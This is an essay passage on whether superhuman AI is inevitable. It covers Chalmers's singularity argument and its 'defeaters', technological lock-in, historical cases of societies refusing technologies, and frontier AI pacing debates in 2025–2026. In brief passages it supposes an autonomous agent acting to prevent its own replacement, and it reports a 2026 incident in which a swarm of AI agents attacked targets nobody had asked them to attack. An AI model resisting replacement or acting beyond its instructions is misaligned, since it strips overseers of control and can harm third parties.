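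Even if each side could detect racing perfectly, it would still need a way to punish it. Between states, the most likely penalty for racing is that the other side starts racing too. Suppose the two developers play their game for ten rounds, and A secretly races from the first while B holds. Compared with holding throughout, A gains one point in each round before B finds out and loses one in each round afterwards, when both are racing. A therefore ends up four points worse off if B needs three rounds to find out, and four points better off if B needs seven. If A starts racing only in the last round, B has no later round in which to retaliate. Anyone who believed that an intelligence explosion was about to begin would think they were in the last round.

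Countries can also leave a treaty lawfully. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their strategic nuclear weapons. It ran for 15 years, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. This risk was tolerable because each side kept enough nuclear weapons to deter the other whatever happened in those six months. Whether six months' warning would be enough for AI depends on how fast a country could gain a decisive lead after withdrawing. If Good was right about the intelligence explosion, six months could be too short.

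## The defence that the singularity thesis already depends on human choices

A defender of the singularity thesis can answer the objection even after giving up both the law of growth and the argument from competition. The objection applies only to people who say that superhuman AI will come whatever anyone decides. A theorist who says that people will build it unless they choose not to has already allowed for choice, so critics who point out that people could refuse are only repeating a condition of the forecast.

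### A conditional argument for superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers gave this conditional version its most careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each of his argument's three premises, and its conclusion, with the clause "absent defeaters".

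1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So superintelligence will exist before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a far more cautious timeline than Kurzweil's date of 2045. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

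He supports premise 1 mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that this emulation would be AI. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster.

Premise 2 of Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, and thinks emulated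 brains would at least help researchers find an extendible method.

Premise 3, Good's intelligence explosion, requires that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, the 49th generation will be over a hundred times more intelligent than the people who started the process. But if the gains keep halving, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence levels off only about 21 per cent above where it began. If the assumption of proportionate gains is false, there will be no explosion, even if people want one. Chalmers regards this assumption as the most crucial in the argument, and Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth apply to it.

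### Refusal as a defeater

These premises are about what people and machines will be able to do. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People might become disinclined to create AI as it drew closer, or governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent it. These are the kind of choices that critics accuse singularity theorists of leaving out.

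A defeater in Chalmers's sense can only stop people from using a capacity that they have. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and was not impressed, wrote on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that "absent defeaters" means "absent anything that may get in the way". If he were right, the argument would be empty. It would be just as true that engineers will build a perpetual motion machine absent anything in the way, because the laws of physics are in the way. But it is false that engineers will build one absent defeaters in Chalmers's sense, because nobody has the capacity to build one. The claim about superintelligence could be false for the same reason, so it isn't trivial.

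In a footnote, Chalmers adds that people who have the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. A reader can therefore reword his conclusion to say that people and their machines will create superintelligence if they want it enough and circumstances allow. The meaning is much the same, but "absent defeaters" suggests that superintelligence is on its way and that refusing it would be an interference, while the reworded version makes it something people have to want and keep wanting. Critics can fairly complain about the emphasis of Chalmers's wording, but not about its logic.

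The clause also makes the conclusion much weaker as a forecast. In a commentary on the argument, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) calls superintelligence likely "but not quite inevitable" and points out that its likelihood depends on how likely defeaters are. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that superintelligence will come if there is no defeater. If she puts the chance of a defeater at 10 per cent, the probability of superintelligence is 81 per cent. If she puts that chance at 80 per cent, the probability falls to 18 per cent. Chalmers argues for the conditional claim that superintelligence will come if there is no defeater. He accepts that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot exclude defeaters, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he says he is happy enough with the limited conclusion.

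Chalmers thinks that motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but finds it far from obvious that there will be any. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the United States government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. This is the argument from competition again, used here to predict what a government will want. New evidence about the foreign power could change what the government wants.

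The conditional defence works for Chalmers, but not for everyone. Kurzweil compared ethical debates to stones in a stream. According to Chalmers, Frank Tipler argued in the same symposium as Prinz that physics makes a singularity inevitable. *On Inevitability*, a blog post from August 2026, says many people wrongly believe that superintelligence is bound to come. It attributes some of the belief's appeal to how quickly machines improve compared with people, which the novelist Samuel Butler noticed in 1863. The objection from choice does apply to people who hold that belief.

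### Working for a singularity

Some early enthusiasts defined themselves by what they did about the singularity. The word "singularitarian" originally meant someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined it as someone who considers the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable and works towards it. He graded this activism at 25 per cent for helping when an opportunity arose, 50 for looking for opportunities, and 80 for planning and creating them. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* describes the early movement as aiming for a singularity that would benefit humanity, though later writers have used the word more loosely.

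Yudkowsky called an event "destiny" if it would happen regardless of what people did, and explicitly contrasted this with the singularity, which would happen because people made it happen. His explicit statement matters because activism alone does not show that activists think the outcome depends on them. A revolutionary may believe that history guarantees the revolution and still hand out leaflets to hasten it.

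Elsewhere in the same document he comes close to contradicting himself. He writes that if humanity survives the next thousand years, someone will eventually create a superintelligence or start enhancing human brains, whatever safeguards are in place. Someone will also create a superweapon if superintelligence does not come first, and "We can only choose which will come first." He wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, which he expected to cause a short, planetwide war. Yet he opposed any attempt to delay nanotechnology, because he thought a ban in the industrial democracies would leave the work to rogue states or terrorists and encourage politicians to regulate AI too.

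Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, recalls that Yudkowsky once seemed more excited than frightened, but later became increasingly struck by how hard it is to make AI reliably friendly. MIRI, the institute he helped to found, now wants a global halt. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion can evidently support either hurrying it or stopping it, so the belief does not settle what people should do.

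Bostrom's principle of differential technological development goes further than Yudkowsky was willing to go in 2000, because it recommends slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. Suppose researchers are eight years away from a method for designing deadly viruses and twelve years away from a vaccine that could stop any of them. The world would then be exposed for four years. If funders moved money and people so that the method took ten years and the vaccine nine, both technologies would still arrive, but the world would not be exposed in between.

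The principle is therefore compatible with Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which predicts what people will eventually be able to do but not in what order. The principle would be pointless if nobody could influence that order, but this doesn't prove that anybody can, and some people in the industry deny it. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published the essay "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) replies that people should reject total technological determinism and that differential development is achievable. Drago also co-founded a technology company, so people within the industry disagree about how much choice they have.

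### Fixed arrival with open results

Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* describes David Wood's *Singularity Principles* as recommendations for making it more likely that "oncoming disruptive technological changes" turn out well. The word "oncoming" implies that these changes will happen, but the recommendations would be pointless unless people could affect the results. Critics can object that this is inconsistent, because if nobody can stop a technology, it is hard to see how anyone could steer it.

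The combination is not a contradiction. Everyone dies, but people can influence when they die and how well they live until then. It is also possible for free choices to make an arrival almost certain. Suppose ten countries agree to ban superhuman AI, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of breaking the ban and succeeding. If these chances are independent, the probability that the ban survives for $T$ years is

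$$0.99^{10T}$$

That is about 61 per cent after five years but less than 1 per cent after 50. The countries have considerable influence over when superhuman AI comes, but hardly any over whether it eventually comes. Yudkowsky's remark about the next thousand years relies on this kind of reasoning, and Chalmers seems to rely on it too when he calls it "probably inevitable" that someone will produce an unconfined AI+.

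But the result depends on the risk staying constant. If the countries improve their inspections and the risk halves every decade, the ban has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting forever. The claim that superhuman AI will come "sooner or later" is therefore partly a prediction that institutions will not improve fast enough. A critic can dispute that prediction without denying anything about the technology.

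The form AI takes also affects its results. If AI+ comes from emulating or enhancing human brains, Chalmers expects it to have broadly human values, with all their imperfections, and he thinks the risks may be smaller. If engineers design it from scratch, more depends on the values they give it. He thinks AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own could be a useful first step, but would be unstable in the long run because someone would eventually build a system with goals. Developers who can choose between these designs have some control over what happens afterwards, even if they cannot prevent AI+.

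How much control people have over the design of superhuman AI depends on why its arrival is supposed to be inevitable. If the reason is competition, the same pressure affects the design, just as it affected the initial conditions that Vinge thought people were free to set. Chalmers concedes that competition may lead developers to ignore safety constraints that slow them down. The position is easier to defend if the reason is only that many people will have many chances to build superhuman AI over a long time. Preventing it permanently would require everyone to refrain from building it for as long as it remains possible, whereas a single developer might be able to build the first system well.

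That helps only if the first system can protect people from worse later ones. Chalmers reports in his reply that Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would stop anyone from creating further AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers answers that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary one of equal intelligence, so by the time it was ready, an ordinary system one level higher would probably exist, and the nanny could not control it.

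Chalmers defines the singularity as an explosion of intelligence, so on his definition it can go well or badly. If the definition includes the loss of human control, whether the singularity happens is not fixed as long as people can influence the results.

### A choice with a deadline

In Chalmers's argument, the motives of machines count as well as those of humans. Every motivational defeater is a human choice until AI exists, but once AI+ exists, machines may do the designing. Chalmers suggests that they might decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they saw that successors would not be in their interests. By then, people might influence the process mainly through their earlier decisions about the machines' values.

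He also considers an AI+ that greatly values creating still more intelligent machines. If it is the first AI+, he thinks a singularity may well be inevitable from then on. If other AI+ systems already exist, they might be able to restrain it. In the first case, the singularity would become inevitable on a particular date, because of what some people had decided to build.

*AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism* (Héder, 2021) describes a similar deadline that does not require superintelligence. Héder defines lock-in as the ability of a few actors to force later generations onto a particular technological path. On this account, determinism can be close to true for everyone born after the path is chosen, even if it was false for the people who chose it. Héder suggests that the scale of efforts to regulate AI may reflect how much lock-in AI could cause. Digital technology is especially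 prone to lock-in because people can copy and reuse it at almost no cost, and he thinks AI is even more prone to it because AI can be both software and an autonomous agent.

Software is easy to copy, so it can spread quickly and leave people less time to change their minds. Going from 1,000 users to a billion takes about 20 doublings, which is 20 years if the number of users doubles annually but less than two years if it doubles every month. But easy copying also makes software easier to replace. A company can update a program on a billion devices overnight, while a railway could not replace its track that fast. When software is hard to replace, it is usually because people have built so much else that depends on it. An autonomous agent could be even harder to replace if it acted to prevent its own replacement.

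Lock-in can also concern values. *What is lock in* cites the philosopher William MacAskill's definition of this kind, in which a single ideology or value system takes control of part or all of the world and persists for an extremely long time. Value lock-in and technological lock-in can each happen without the other. A regime might keep its ideology for centuries while replacing all its machines, and people can be stuck with a railway gauge whatever they believe.

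According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Bareis and Katzenbach argue that national AI strategies create their own lock-in, because investors need returns and governments have to keep their promises. If so, these commitments may make some choices about superhuman AI harder well before anyone knows how to build it.

Deciding everything early has its own problems. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control": nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, but by the time they are apparent, society often depends on the technology too heavily to control it easily. Anyone who wants early restrictions on AI has to ask people to accept the drawbacks before there is proof of harm, because by the time there is proof, it may be too late.

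### How much AI research AI does

How close the deadline is depends partly on how much of AI development people have already handed over to AI. If AI went from leading almost none of a hypothetical laboratory's research to leading a quarter of it over one year, under human supervision, that would not mean that the laboratory now worked much faster or that its staff had given up a quarter of their control.

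If AI did its quarter of the work in no time at all, and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only $1/0.75 \approx 1.33$ times as fast. To double the speed in this way, AI would have to take over at least half the work. (The calculation is rough, since AI may also speed up the work that it does not lead.)

The share of work that AI leads also does not measure how much control supervisors keep over decisions. Supervisors who can reject or stop the work still have the power to produce one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters. In practice, they would lose some of that power if they began to approve work they no longer had time to understand. A better measure of their control would be how often they overrule the AI and whether they can explain the results they accept.

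### Whose choice it is

Even if the people who supervise AI research keep all their power, they are a very small group. Chalmers writes that "we" might decide that a singularity would be a bad thing and prevent the research, but he doesn't specify who would decide. Some critics think that is the most important question. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* points out that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, are the ones building it, and calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". Predicting that superintelligence is coming anyway does help to justify building it. The warnings may still be sincere, because someone may build a dangerous machine while honestly believing that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first.

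The proposed remedies can concentrate power too. Goertzel objects that Bostrom would regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small set of government-approved researchers, and that Yudkowsky more openly favours the view that it might be best for a small elite group to develop it in secret. Goertzel builds AI himself and has an interest in avoiding such restrictions, and his own AI Nanny would give a single machine a veto over everyone else's research. His objection still applies to the conditional defence, which has a drawback: limiting superhuman AI to fewer builders makes it easier for them to refuse to build it but gives everyone else less say.

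Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same disagreement in the three texts they compare. MIRI would leave the decisions to governments acting together, Andreessen to entrepreneurs and markets, and DAIR to the communities that AI harms.

Naughton complains that determinism removes politics. A theorist who says that the future of AI depends on the decisions of a few developers is not a determinist, but on that view most citizens would have no more say than if determinism were true. Legislation could give them more say, because a legislature's decision binds every company in the country and voters can replace the legislators. But if Héder is right about lock-in, many of the people bound by the decision will be born too late to vote on it.

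## Whether societies have refused technologies they could have built

Chalmers's argument allows for people to refuse superintelligence, but that possibility would matter little if no society had ever refused anything comparable. Critics need cases in which people could have built something, stood to gain from it, and went without it. The histories of the bicycle and the lathe don't qualify, because people ended up with the capability regardless of which design was adopted.

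### Two collections of cases

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies, many of which had seemed inevitable at the time. Maas, who studies AI governance, has been compiling a list of such cases. When he described it in an online comment, it contained about 160 candidates, many of which he said needed much further analysis.

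His examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered, and the radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early internet-like network. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

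Many of the other cases are not refusals. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody thought of it. For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. That is good evidence that the timing of a technology can depend on accidents, but a mistake about the law is not a collective decision about sawmills. Maas also attributes the decline of the early electric car to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine. Batteries of the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, so taste can't be the whole explanation.

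Maas accepts that the reasons for restraint are hard to establish. In some cases officials thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, and in others they were fighting among themselves. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". He still concludes that the record of restraint is better than one would expect from rational self-interest, but not that restraining AI would be easy or even wise.

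AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies how AI might develop, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it might harm others. A government that cancels a weapon to save money does not qualify. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then pick promising ones to study. Their *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, lists three cases they had investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and eleven plausible cases they had not, including human genetic engineering, fracking and several kinds of weapon.

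In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from the three cases investigated. He thinks social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have the most influence early on. Preventing people from using a technology also slows its development. Nuclear power at first followed the usual pattern, in which each doubling of total capacity cuts the cost by a constant fraction. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. Korzekwa estimates that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build.

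Refusal is hard to separate from cost in the case of nuclear power, because political decisions helped to set its price. Nuclear power now costs more than its competitors, but that doesn't show that economics alone caused its decline.

Korzekwa's main doubt about his own cases is whether those who held back would have gained much by going ahead. He estimates that infecting volunteers on purpose might have made covid vaccines available over a month earlier, which would have saved thousands of people and could have brought an economic gain of billions to trillions of dollars. But it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna could have collected much of that value, and he cannot tell whether the temptation in his cases was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If most of the benefit would have gone to the world at large, a company that passed it up did not resist much temptation.

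### Five refusals

Four questions help separate strong cases of refusal from weak ones. The answers below are rough, and the reasons for them matter more than the labels.

| | Could people have built it? | Was there a real advantage? | Did they refuse by choice? | Did the refusal last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | Yes | Some, but less for nuclear powers | Largely | Not in the Soviet Union |
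| **Human reproductive cloning** | Probably | Very little | Yes | So far |
| **Heritable genome editing** | Yes, unreliably | Small at present | Yes | A scientist broke it in 2018 |
| **A geoengineering experiment** | Yes | Potentially vast, but for nobody in particular | Yes | For that project |
| **Delivery drones in Canberra** | Yes | Modest | Partly | Locally |

By the late 1960s the United States had biological weapons that had worked in field trials. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development and production for every country that joined. Many people found the weapons repugnant, but American officials also calculated that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, while poorer countries might gain a great deal.

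The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who might have discovered it sooner.

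Vinge's prediction that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets the technology first fits the history of biological weapons fairly well. But the United States gave these weapons up and did not lose the Cold War as a result. Refusing a weapon hurts a country in competition only if the weapon gives its rivals a decisive advantage. Biological weapons gave neither side that advantage because each could already destroy the other. Superhuman AI might provide one, and leaders would be reluctant to refuse it if they even believed that it would.

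The longest-lasting clear refusal in biology is the refusal to use reproductive cloning on humans. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only lamb from 277 cloned eggs. In 2018 Chinese researchers announced two cloned monkeys, from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. Nobody has shown that the method can produce a healthy human baby, but the monkey births suggest that a determined clinic could eventually manage it, after many miscarriages and probably some sick infants. Dozens of countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

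The prohibition on human cloning has lasted, but hardly anyone wants a clone. Infertile couples have other options, and a country that cloned its citizens would have to wait twenty years to find out whether it had gained anything. Because the prohibition has faced very little pressure, it is weak evidence of how people behave when a technology would make them rich or safe.

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child can pass on, is more tempting because it might one day prevent disease or enhance ability. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born later. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, but none had publicly warned about them. Other researchers condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court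 sentenced him to three years in prison.

A defender of determinism can point out that one man was enough to break the rule. Critics can answer that his breach did not start a race, and that China punished him rather than celebrating a national first. Both are right, and which point matters more depends on how much damage a single breach can do. He changed the lives of three children but did not make it much easier for anyone else to do the same.

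### The experiment that never released its dust

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Korzekwa estimates the possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. Even the lowest benefit is a hundred times the highest cost, so the incentive to use it is by far the largest of the five.

Researchers at Harvard University planned to release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they called off a flight over northern Sweden, meant only to test the equipment, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having released anything, and cost had little to do with it. Korzekwa is not completely sure how small advocacy groups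 could stop experiments of this kind, but he suspects that the public distrusts attempts to manipulate the environment.

Opponents of geoengineering argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because they have stopped the experiments. A refusal can sustain itself this way for a long time, though it can also end quickly. Scientists largely avoided the subject until 2006, when a prominent scientist broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released small balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone's permission, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

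Korzekwa's problem of who gains also applies to geoengineering. A government that cooled the planet would pay the full cost, share the benefits with everyone, and be blamed for the next drought. Warming has done fairly little damage so far, so governments have not yet had the strongest incentive to try geoengineering.

### The drones of Bonython

Naughton's later column *What opposition to delivery drones shows about big tech’s disrespect for democracy* (2024) describes a case much closer to ordinary politics. Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began delivering coffee and snacks in July 2018 in Bonython, a suburb of Canberra. Residents fought back with newsletters, doorknocking and freedom of information requests. Naughton writes that "in due course it paid off", because Wing announced in August 2023 that it would leave the Canberra area. He concludes that citizens can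 and should challenge the myth of inevitability.

*Resisting technological inevitability* (Zenz and Powles, 2024) examines Wing's drone delivery trial in Bonython, drawing on more than a thousand pages of released government documents and evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. Only 164 of Bonython's roughly 4,000 residents could order from the drones, but the others still heard them. A campaign group, Bonython Against Drones, collected 1,043 signatures and found that 80 per cent of the residents it spoke to opposed the trial. Wing told the inquiry that only 40 per cent of the feedback it had received was negative. The territory's government had listed fifteen risks before the trial, including noise and harm to wildlife, but left Wing to do most of the work of dealing with residents.

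The study also covers four years that Naughton's column leaves out. Wing ended the Bonython trial in February 2019, a few weeks before its licence expired, but by April it was running a commercial service in the north of Canberra. The inquiry's recommendations in July were modest. Wing kept flying in the city until 2023, when it said it was leaving because it wanted to work from shopping centres and had not found a suitable one in Canberra. Gizmodo Australia noted that giving up its own warehouses would cut the company's costs considerably. The residents' campaign may have contributed to the decision, but Wing has never said so, and the documents do not establish it.

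Meanwhile, Wing had expanded in Queensland, where nobody organised a comparable campaign. It later stopped delivering anywhere in Australia to concentrate on growing demand in the United States (Nelson, 2026, *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*). By October 2026, Wing and Walmart were preparing to serve nearly 20 American metropolitan areas (Schlosser, 2026, *Walmart prepares to take off in Amazon’s backyard with Seattle-area drone delivery in 2027*).

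Zenz and Powles write that the residents' resistance "falsifies the logic of inevitability". It does refute the claim that people will put up with drones because they have no choice. Bonython Against Drones also got the federal transport department to accept that its noise regulations covered drones, which the department had denied. But the residents decided, at most, where a company would fly and under what rules. If a determinist had predicted in 2018 that delivery drones would spread, that prediction would still be largely correct.

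### When several people invent the same thing

Defenders of inevitability point to inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has the necessary parts, and that individual genius matters less than people suppose.

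This argument is convincing for the inventions on the list. If Bell had decided the telephone was a bad idea, the world would still have had telephones. The same reasoning suggests that one AI researcher who resigns on principle, or perhaps even one company that closes, will not change much in the long run.

The list is much weaker evidence about what whole societies can refuse. Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law, for the same sort of customer. Either could have replaced the other because nothing stopped either of them. A law against telephones would have applied to both, and the list doesn't show what would have happened then. Some entries are also discoveries rather than technologies, such as sunspots, which anyone with a telescope could find.

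Nor can the list show what share of possible inventions people actually make, because an invention that nobody made cannot appear on it. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used a simple model of chance in the 1960s that shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 inventions are possible and inventors make 1,000 successful attempts, each landing on one of the inventions at random. The expected share of inventions that receive exactly $k$ attempts is then close to

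$$\frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

A long list of simultaneous inventions is compatible with a large number of missed ones. Suppose 1,000 inventors each choose one of 1,000 possible inventions at random. About 368 inventions would get one inventor, about 264 would get two or more, and about 368 would get none. A historian who studied only the 264 could conclude that inventions are inevitable, even though more than a third were missed. Real inventors do not choose at random, and they keep trying, so many of the missed inventions would be made later.

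### Cases that leave no trace

Maas thinks a similar bias leads people to underestimate restraint. Historians write about new weapons and broken treaties, but mention rejected proposals only in footnotes, if anyone recorded them. Later readers may also assume that a technology nobody built could never have worked. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, he adds that physical evidence is selective too. The Kushan, a people of ancient Central and South Asia, built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar. Because lightning burned them down, they are much less well known than the stone buildings of Rome.

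Bias can also make refusal look more common than it is. Researchers who search for restraint tend to find it, and an official who cancels a failing project has good reason to call the decision prudent. Secret breaches also inflate the count of refusals. They made the Biological Weapons Convention look more successful than it was for most of two decades, and other apparent refusals may involve similar breaches. Neither collection of cases can show how often societies adopt technologies that tempt them, because that would require a list of tempting technologies drawn up before anyone knew what would become of them.

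A technology that has been refused so far could also still be built later. If the chance of somebody producing a human clone were 2 per cent a year, the prohibition would have had about a 55 per cent chance of surviving the 30 years since Dolly ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$), but only a 13 per cent chance of surviving the next hundred. Thirty years without a known human clone are therefore compatible with a prohibition that will probably fail within a lifetime. Bostrom's completion conjecture has no deadline, so none of these cases could refute it yet.

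Very long refusals would support the critics, but they mostly come from the distant past. Maas's best-known example is the Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, which many historians would call strict control rather than a ban. Determinists often dismiss such cases. Maas quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought that technical change followed a more regular path under capitalism than in ancient China or Rome because an "economic force field" guided it. Maas replies that there is no principled way to decide which societies count, since historians still disagree about whether coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement made the Industrial Revolution possible.

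Historical cases of refusal shouldn't be thrown out, but their weight should depend on how much competition people faced, as Dafoe's theory would suggest. Tokugawa Japan, for example, was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. It rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

### How AI compares

The cost and size of the facilities needed for advanced AI may make it easier to restrain than embryo editing, but it may be hard to tell what those facilities are being used for. A well-equipped fertility laboratory can edit an embryo, whereas developing the most capable AI models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to carry over better if powerful AI needs large facilities and easily tracked equipment. But he also notes that a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI may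 look much like one updating a search engine. A cloned baby, by contrast, would be hard to mistake for a permitted experiment.

AI's commercial value is a strong reason to doubt that countries would refuse it. Maas lists three features that seem to have helped countries give up technologies unilaterally: slow development toward an uncertain payoff with nothing profitable along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He finds all three absent or weaker in AI. Developers can sell each model while they work on the next, as Kurzweil's company did with speech recognition. Korzekwa also expects companies to capture more of the value from AI than anyone could from geoengineering or nuclear power. He put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion in 2023, and spending has grown greatly since.

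Sales of existing models could give governments some leverage, because the income helps pay for new ones. A ban on selling certain systems might slow research, much as blocking nuclear plants slowed learning about reactors. Korzekwa is very unsure about this, since a company might develop a dangerous system without releasing it widely.

Whether a technology is refused depends only partly on how many actors could build it. Thousands of clinics and laboratories could attempt to edit embryos for birth, but nearly all refrain because their profession condemns it and they could lose their licences. Only a few companies can build the most capable AI, but they compete with one another. Few people worked on geoengineering when the taboo on it took hold, whereas Korzekwa points out that many researchers have already invested their careers in AI.

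AI may also leave less room for failure. To someone worried about nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so stopping most plants removes most of the danger. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a refusal as successful as the one against nuclear power would not be enough. The rule against editing embryos could survive He Jiankui's breach because it affected so few people, but if Good was right about machines that design better machines, a rule against superhuman AI might not survive its first breach.

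## What decisions about frontier AI in 2025 and 2026 show

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, stopped parts of their work several times in 2026. They had paying customers and close rivals, unlike the laboratories that refrained from cloning people. Their decisions therefore test the competing positions under commercial pressure, which most of the historical cases lacked.

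Critics who say that people decide the course of technology should expect deliberate choices to change what developers build, or when. Vinge and others who argue from competition also expect some restraint, but only restraint that is brief, covers part of the work, or depends on what rivals do. Someone who believes in a law of growth expects the trend to continue regardless. Whether a pause supports the critics therefore depends on how long it lasted, how much work stopped, and whether the developer would still have paused with a rival about to overtake it. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to disclose.

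### From a prohibition to a slower pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support for doing so. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) points out that ten months later developers had no formal agreement even to slow down. Siegler compares the mood that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admits that the comparison fails because no one was enforcing a rule against overtaking.

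Employees of AI companies used a milder phrase, "Pacing the Frontier", as the title of an open letter in July 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, adopted the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

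Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. The 2025 statement was about whether superintelligence should be developed at all, whereas Amodei's essay is about its timing and results.

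He was more explicit in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of developers and societies, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is close to Vinge's position in 1993 that the technology's arrival was more or less settled but its results were still open.

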